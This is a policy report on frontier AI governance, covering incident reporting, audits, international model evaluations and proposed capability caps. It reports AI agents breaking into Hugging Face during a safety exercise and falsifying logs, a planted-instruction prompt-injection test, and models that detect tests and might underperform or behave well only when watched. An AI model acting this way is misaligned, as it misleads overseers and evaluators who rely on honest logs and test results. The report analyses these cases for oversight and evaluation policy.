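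The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 avoided that suspicion by concentrating on access and development. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier. The declaration is voluntary and sets no procedure for developers. At the summit, several companies also promised to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but neither promise concerns catastrophic risk.

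### Who checks, and what they can find

All of these instruments rely first on what companies report about themselves. Publication adds some pressure, because journalists, rivals and former employees can compare a framework with what the company does. California also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a published claim can become evidence against the company. But a developer may black out trade secrets and security details, provided it says why and keeps the full version for five years.

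There is almost no peer review for AI of the kind used under the nuclear safety convention, where governments question one another's reports. The Council of Europe's conference could provide it but hasn't started work.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for disclosing a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law covering only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection costs a government very little and needs no inspectors, but it works less well in countries where employees fear the state as well as their employer.

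Fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A fine would hurt a developer mainly by making the breach public.

Independent audits are the most demanding check in the table. An auditor examines a company's records and interviews its staff to find out whether it followed its procedures, whereas an evaluation examines the model. A company could therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model, or fail because of poor records even if its model is harmless.

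### One incident report, from the company to a foreign government

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026. The break-in is a useful test of how widely an incident report would be shared.

The developer first has to notice what happened, which is harder if the agents have falsified logs, as these did. Its lawyers then have to decide whether the event fits the legal definition. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

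- someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

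Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the July break-in, so the first and third items on the list don't apply. The fourth might, because of the falsified logs, but the developer could argue that the deception happened during a test or didn't raise the risk of catastrophe enough. The theft of a frontier model's weights would fall outside the list if nobody had been hurt yet, although a foreign government would probably want to know about it more than almost anything else.

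Europe has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines an incident without physical damage and finds that the Act's definition would not require a report. The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as incidents. This seems to cover the theft of model weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that breaks into somebody else's computers.

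In California, the company must report a qualifying event to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York will require companies to report within 72 hours. California keeps the reports out of public records and will publish an anonymised summary once a year.

California's officials may then forward the report to the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to. No federal law specifies what the federal government should do with it. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees of serious incidents (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), but the report would still stay inside the United States.

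Finally, the US government decides whether to tell other countries, which it has no duty to do. It could call an ally or use its new incident channel with China, though neither side has defined "incident" for that channel. A report can therefore fail at four points: the developer may not notice the incident, a lawyer may read the definition narrowly, the state office may not forward the report, or the federal government may choose not to share it. The victim may well make the incident public before a report gets through.

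A foreign government can avoid most of this by placing the duty on the company. The EU does so for anyone who offers a systemic-risk model in Europe, and an American developer reports to the Commission without going through Washington. Smaller countries could try this together. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that middle powers set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents, and make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements. The approach works only on companies that want to sell there, and it won't reveal an accident in a military laboratory.

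### Why governments accept these rules

Process rules impose little burden, partly because the largest developers already do much of what the rules require. Making existing practice mandatory slows nobody down much, and it stops competitors from saving money by doing less. Companies have asked for such laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* recommends a national framework based on what the state safety laws have in common. A single federal rule would also spare companies from following several slightly different state ones.

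Governments like having discretion, and some say so openly. When North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe convention in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom it gives states to fit measures to their own legal systems, as reported in Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes much of the convention as the language of encouragement rather than of precise legal rights. This wording also makes signing easier, because a government can sign without knowing exactly what it will have to change.

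These rules also expose few secrets. An incident report normally goes to the developer's own government, and none of the instruments in the table sends a foreign inspector into a data centre, so the transparency–security trade-off barely arises. The policy paper *Radical Optionality* includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection and secure information-sharing between governments among the steps governments can take immediately without hindering innovation much.

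However, light obligations do not guarantee ratification. The Council of Europe convention requires little of its parties and has many signatories, but it has only one ratification after two years.

### Paper compliance

Critics say that companies can obey rules like these without becoming any safer. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article, dismisses the White House accord as self-regulation, which it equates with no regulation. The objection also applies to the binding laws, because SB 53 holds a company to a standard that the company wrote.

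Those standards differ a good deal. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares how companies decided in 2025 when a model needed extra safeguards. Meta's framework required them only if the model had all the "enabling capabilities" for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. One company could therefore pause a model while another released a similar one, and both would be following their own rules. Legal penalties may make this worse, because lawyers will prefer vague promises if their company can be fined for breaking precise ones.

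Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their earlier article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If that is right, both governments should want effective rules, because rules that are not followed would leave each exposed to the other's accidents.

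Much of the development process leaves records. An auditor with enough access can find out when a company ran its safety tests, whether a manager approved the release before or after seeing the results, and whether engineers reported an incident that never reached the regulator. Falsifying all these records consistently is difficult in a company where hundreds of people saw what happened. So Martin and Kelly seem right that outsiders can audit a procedure, and the charge of paper compliance is strongest where nobody audits it.

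But an audit can't improve a weak standard. If a developer's framework commits it to at least 200 hours of expert testing of whether a model helps with biological weapons, an auditor can count the hours, but almost anything would satisfy a commitment to "appropriate testing". Legislators would have to specify some of the frameworks' content themselves. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that developers report auditable measures of how far AI has automated their own research. They would report these every quarter, and any major change within four business days.

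All this depends on an auditing profession that barely exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders still have no reliable way to check companies' safety and security claims. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from audits of limited length and access to continuous checking that should withstand deception. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that someone oversee the auditors, as an American public board has done for company accountants since the Enron fraud.

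The lower levels may be enough for a regulator that can question the company again, search its records and prosecute it for lying. A rival government has none of these powers and has more reason to suspect deception, so it would probably want something close to the highest level, which nobody yet knows how to provide. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, may satisfy state officials, but the Chinese government would have to rely on an American auditor's word about an American company.

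## Will states accept mandatory evaluations, and can they trust each other's results?

An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, but finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing it. The European Union and China both require companies to test certain models, and every major American developer lets the US government test models before release. But there is no public sign that any government has let a rival's experts examine an unreleased model, or promised to act on a result the rival helped produce.

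An evaluation requirement can include up to three duties. A duty to test requires the developer to find out what its model can do, but the developer may run the tests itself. A duty of access requires it to let a government or an independent organisation run tests too. A duty to act requires someone to respond to a bad result, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying release. If the law contained only a duty to test, a developer could record a dangerous result and release the model the same day. Adding a duty of access would let the government find out, but not stop the release.

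| | Duty to test | Duty of access | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Yes; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | Yes, for certain services open to the public | Yes, officials question the service before launch | Yes, a service that fails cannot launch |
| United States (federal) | No | No, but the major developers give access voluntarily | No |
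| Britain | No | No, but some developers give access voluntarily | No |

Most other governments have not settled which models they would test. Of the twenty middle-power jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, seventeen define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description, which leaves room for argument about whether a particular model is covered.

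### Europe's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in Europe, wherever the company is based, to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods and reduce the risks it finds. The evaluation must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks: incidents involving weapons of mass destruction or similar materials, models that escape human control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and damage to people's basic rights.

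The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign it at all, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

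Under the Code's safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, tests the model, and withholds it if the risk exceeds that level. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. So the Code contains versions of all three duties, but the company sets the limit that triggers the duty to act, a weakness California's law shares.

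The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

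So far the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, some of them about independent external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself. The Act lets it appoint outside experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

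The Office probably can't test every model thoroughly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results.

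Europe's example shows that a large market can impose tests on foreign companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether a state would accept tests that might hold back its own leading developers, since most of the models in question are American. The Commission may also find its strongest powers hard to use. Soares writes that after it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Trump would probably object more strongly to an order withdrawing an American model from sale.

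### What China tests for

China sets a stricter condition for release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Officials from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then test the service with their own questions.

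A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

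This assessment mainly covers what a service says to the public. A model could handle every political question as the standard requires and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The 2023 measures also exclude models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China, so a model for internal or military use needs no assessment under them.

Even so, Chinese companies are used to giving officials access before launch and waiting for permission. Beijing could add tests for biological or cyber risks without first having to establish its authority to stop a release. This makes China a more plausible party to an evaluation agreement than its opposition to a slowdown might suggest, provided that Chinese officials do the testing. Nothing in its domestic rules suggests that it would let in foreign testers.

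### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so all the major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings.

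This wide access has a weak legal basis. CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it. Officials were also reportedly considering a compulsory review before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government would find it hard to rely on the results of these tests without seeing the rules.

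Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These are the closest precedents for two governments testing a frontier model together. But Britain and the United States already share some of their most sensitive intelligence, and neither company needed either government's approval to release its model.

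Companies have good reasons to volunteer for government testing. Government testers know about classified threats that a company can't study alone, and cooperating may help prevent testing from becoming mandatory. Voluntary testing is least dependable when a company expects an embarrassing result or is rushing to beat a competitor, because it can then give testers less time or narrower access.

### What the institutes learned by testing together

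Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China, belong to an international network of testing bodies. The members set it up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

The network has run several joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) describes one that studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a two-part test of AI agents.

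Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent opened might contain a planted instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. The larger model behaved acceptably in 46 percent of cases on average and the smaller one in 23 percent.

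Two other models graded the agents, and human annotators also graded them for comparison. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. The annotators also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

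In the part on hacking, led by Britain, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two openly available models 119 practice break-ins, ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability.

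The exercise showed that nine governments can agree on tasks, divide the work and publish their mistakes. This was easier than a treaty would be, because the testers relied largely on public tests and no participant was examining a rival's secret model. Seah and colleagues were studying methods more than models, and they warn against reading much into small score differences. The United States was not among the nine, although the testers used American software. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

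### What attracts governments to testing and what deters them

Testing gives governments information they would otherwise have to get from companies or spies. CAISI says its agreements help the US government understand what models can do and where the country stands in international competition. For a country with no frontier developer, joining a test team could give early warning of attacks that its hospitals or banks will soon face. Companies accept the burden of testing partly because some governments can make it a condition of market access.

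Governments can also agree to measure a danger while they still disagree about how serious it is, as Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Critics of earlier proposals for an international agency had argued that it would need a shared view of the risks, which governments did not yet have. Belfield replies that evaluations would supply the evidence for one. This probably helps to explain why Bessent could talk about comparing testing methods with China while Trump was rejecting limits. Evaluations become less attractive if a bad result automatically blocks a release, because governments that sign the agreement must then decide in advance how much danger is too much.

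The most obvious reason a state might resist mandatory evaluations is that they could expose its companies' trade secrets. A tester who only types questions into a model learns little about how the company built it. But serious testing may require a version without safeguards, details of the training, or the parameters themselves. A foreign tester with a copy of the parameters would have most of what a thief would want. Even without a copy, a tester using the version without safeguards would have access to a more dangerous model than any the public can use.

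The tests can be hazardous too. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, experts have to write questions about making one and record the correct answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber material. A military power also has reason to keep its best questions about cyberattacks secret, because they may reveal which methods it uses itself.

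A testing delay matters less to a country if its rivals face the same delay. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If a mandatory test took six weeks and only American companies had to take it, they could lose about a fifth of that lead. If Chinese companies had to wait as long, the test would slow both countries but need not change the lead. An American president would therefore find it easier to defend a testing requirement in a treaty with China than the same requirement in American law alone.

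### Why an honest result may not convince a rival

Suppose the United States and China agree to test every frontier model for the ability to break into well-protected networks, and to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above a set threshold. Each country's institute tests its own companies' models. An American official tells Beijing that a new model scored below the threshold. Chinese officials would want to know how the American institute reached that result before believing it.

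A state deciding whether to trust another's results would first look at how much access the testing institute had to the model. If testers have only a few days with the public version, they may conclude that the model can't do something when it is only refusing to. They can learn far more from weeks with a version without safeguards, but the developer still knows the model better and may not tell them everything.

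China would also want to see the test questions. If the Americans published them, developers could train future models on them, and the scores would mean less. The network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. But if the questions stay secret, China can't tell whether they were hard enough to reveal a dangerous model.

States also need to know whether the model tested is the one in use. A company could submit a weaker version than the one it uses, or improve the model after the test. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, can show that two files are identical, but not which file is running in a data centre that inspectors have never entered. Even an unchanged model can become more capable if the company gives it better tools.

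Some models can tell that they are being tested. In the network's English-language tasks, Seah and colleagues found that the agent seemed aware of the simulation in at least two cases with one model and five with the other. One agent submitted an application in the name of an invented person and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. Crude test tools explain many of these cases, and nothing suggests that the agents were hiding an ability. But a more capable model might behave well only when it detects a test, or perform below its ability. Its own developer might not notice, and an institute could then report a false result in good faith.

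Even if all of this went well, the score would still depend on the testers' methods. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in front of the model.

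A dangerous-capability test could produce the same kind of gap, though ARC-AGI-3 itself doesn't measure danger. If a treaty set its threshold at 80 percent, Astra would fall below it with the standard harness, at 62.7 percent, and above it with the other harness, at 99.9 percent. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. States writing a treaty on misuse would have more reason to use the higher score, because an attacker would choose whichever software worked best.

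METR's estimates of the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, vary even more. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated it at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the method, and did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. With a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, the model would pass by one method and fail by the other two. With a threshold of 100 hours, it would fail by only one.

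The number of attempts also matters. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at a certain break-in on each independent attempt, its average score on that task is 20 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A defender who faces repeated attacks should care more about the second figure. Mixed results like this occurred in the network's exercise, where each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks in one of the two sets of hacking tasks.

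A government could choose an evaluation method that makes its own companies' models look safe, while a rival chose one that makes the same models look dangerous, without either falsifying results. American estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests caused a similar dispute in the 1970s.

High scores are easier to trust than low ones. If Chinese testers show an American model breaking into a protected network, the Americans can repeat the demonstration, but if American testers report that the model failed, China can always suspect that they didn't try hard enough. A treaty could therefore let each side test the other's released models and challenge a low score with a demonstration. The United States has already tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. Chinese testers have a harder task, because the leading American companies keep their best models on their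 own servers. Neither country could use this method on a model that the other had not released.

### How far the proposed remedies go

Shared protocols would reduce honest disagreements about method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first shared protocol from the NAAIMES network, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, check that the test measures it, and record every change they make. Evaluators should all score answers in the same way, but those who want to know the most a model can do may need to adapt their instructions to each model, because instructions that suit one model may hide another's abilities.

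The network's guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out agent testing, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. An agreement about weapons or loss of control would need all of these. The members have said they will cover agents next. In February 2026 they still considered it an open question how much information evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

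A protocol can also go out of date. If a treaty prescribed a particular harness, testers would begin to underestimate models' capabilities as soon as developers built a better one. The parties would need a technical committee that could update the method without renegotiating the treaty, though they could still disagree over the committee's decisions.

Joint test teams would let each side see how thoroughly the other had tested its models. The 1988 measurement of a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site shows that rivals can test together when both leaders want to, but the Soviet Union could limit the American visitors to taking measurements with a cable in a hole. AI testers need to explore a model, and the more freely they do so, the more they learn about what it can do for its owner.

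A secure facility could reduce that exposure. The developer would load the model onto computers that neither government controlled alone, both governments would supply tests, and the computers would release only an agreed result. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might let a rival test a model without seeing its parameters. But they would not establish that the tested model was the one in use, and both governments would have to trust the computers.

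Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's test results in place of its own. Companies would like this because they could take one test instead of several. It requires more trust than the other remedies, since nobody repeats the work. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but this did not fully take effect for human medicines until 2019, after each had assessed the other's inspectors. Friendly regulators needed two decades to do this for a well-understood industry, so mutual recognition between the United States and China is a distant prospect, though Britain, the EU and Japan could begin much sooner.

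### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

Two proposals would make an international body responsible for establishing this kind of trust. One, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), suggests an International AI Organization that certifies countries rather than companies. Members would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

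The proposal borrows from existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO reviews how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States restricts new flights by airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards. A similar organisation for AI would examine regulators' work and might never need access to AI models. Governments worried about secrets would find this easier to accept than testing by foreign teams.

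But certification would work only if regulators were honest about their own leading companies, and a rival state would doubt that. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involved AI from an uncertified country. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme excludes AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could be fully certified while developing its most dangerous model in secret.

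Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect companies and data centres directly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow in five phases: national institutes test frontier models, those institutes strengthen their network, summits agree on common safeguards, compliance monitoring begins, and inspectors trial visits to data centres. Countries that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips.

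The first two phases have largely happened since he wrote in 2024, though without China in the network. The third has not gone as he hoped. Recent summits have focused on access and development, and the network has turned towards the science of measurement. The chip incentive is also weak for the United States, which controls much of the supply. It might appeal to China, but only if Washington were willing to lift restrictions it has just tightened.

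The nuclear agency's history gives Belfield's plan some support, because its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors and became intrusive over decades. There may not be that much time with AI. His plan also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and he accepts that it would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

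Belfield proposes that national regulators eventually approve large training runs in advance and decide whether a tested model may be released. A developer whose model failed could add safeguards, retrain it and try again. But advance approval would become a capability cap if a regulator concluded that no safeguards could make a sufficiently powerful model safe enough to train.

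## What would a capability cap forbid, and what are the arguments for and against it?

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have accepted a general cap on frontier AI. The United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Proposed caps range from a one-sentence appeal to a full draft treaty. Most come from researchers, but OpenAI proposed one on 30 November.

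### What the proposals would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed. Its rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must let inspectors see its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
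- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could give those models no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Without that limit, companies could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The 10^24 limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much compute, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high. The treaty would therefore push new training back to an earlier scale instead of freezing it at the current one. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

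To support the limit, governments would also have to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. They would have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to monitor. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. They would try to bring in every other country, and members would deny AI chips to those that stayed out. The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

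*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar combination of a compute limit, monitored data centres and research restrictions. It presents this combination as an option governments should keep open in case they conclude that further development is unacceptable.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different approach, a "hardwired pause" that would limit chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Some of these could have an approved model built into the circuits. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* ("How a pause in AI development could work") that the pause could last a decade or more. The English version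 in Mint adds that international "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for declared research.

The hardwired pause would probably need the cooperation of several countries besides the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

Two public appeals from 2025 are much less specific and set no numerical limits. The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

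OpenAI's proposal would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew and people became more capable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people"), the company would leave the standards to an agreement among laboratories. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

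On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for an American law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. This would slow development without capping it, since a company could use a model of any ability once the wait ended. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research.

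| Proposal | What it would limit | How long | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | Until development is safe, possibly decades | The United States and China first, then all countries |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | About ten years, perhaps more | The United States, China and probably the main chip suppliers |
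| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Unacceptable uses and behaviour | Not specified | Governments |
| OpenAI's proposal | How far AI may surpass people | Limits would rise over time | Frontier developers |

### Ability, compute, chips, research or behaviour?

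MIRI would prefer to cap ability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, partly avoids this problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually followed. If it gave those tokens a probability of one in ten on average (strictly, the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap would forbid models from going below a certain value. Developers can watch perplexity fall during training and can usually forecast it fairly well, which would let them stop before crossing the limit.

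But perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the legal limit and still become much more capable because its developer had taught it to reason for longer. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

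Training compute is easier to count in advance, but it leaves out algorithms, data and the computation a model uses after training. Finke observes that even a limit below the level developers commonly use would therefore not pause AI development.

A limit on chips would apply to physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). But a chip limit doesn't address better algorithms or the chips that companies already own. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of those chips. Inference chips could also help with training, because developers often use one model's output to train another. Chips that run only approved models would reduce this problem, since a developer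 couldn't use them to run an improved version.

Restricting research would address algorithmic progress directly but is hard to define. Work that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a dangerous general model cheaper. MIRI calls research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but considers them necessary here. It thinks they are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A government would still have to monitor what those people work on, and some could move to another field or country.

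A ban on specific behaviour most directly addresses what the public fears. For example, a red line might forbid an AI from copying itself onto other computers without permission. But a developer could comply by training the model not to do this, without removing its ability to do so. The rule would be a cap only if it required that the model be unable to copy itself.

### How a compute cap erodes

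The 400-billion-parameter model in the opening section took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 36 times MIRI's limit. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with one thirty-sixth of the compute, they could build it without breaking the cap.

The time this takes depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years is log(36) ÷ log(r). MIRI uses a factor of 3, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of past progress. Researchers dispute the rate, so the table below also shows results for factors of 6 and 16. The last column assumes that the first dangerous model would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a made-up figure because nobody knows the real one.

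| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches the 3.6 × 10^25 run | Years until it matches a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 1.3 | 2.5 |

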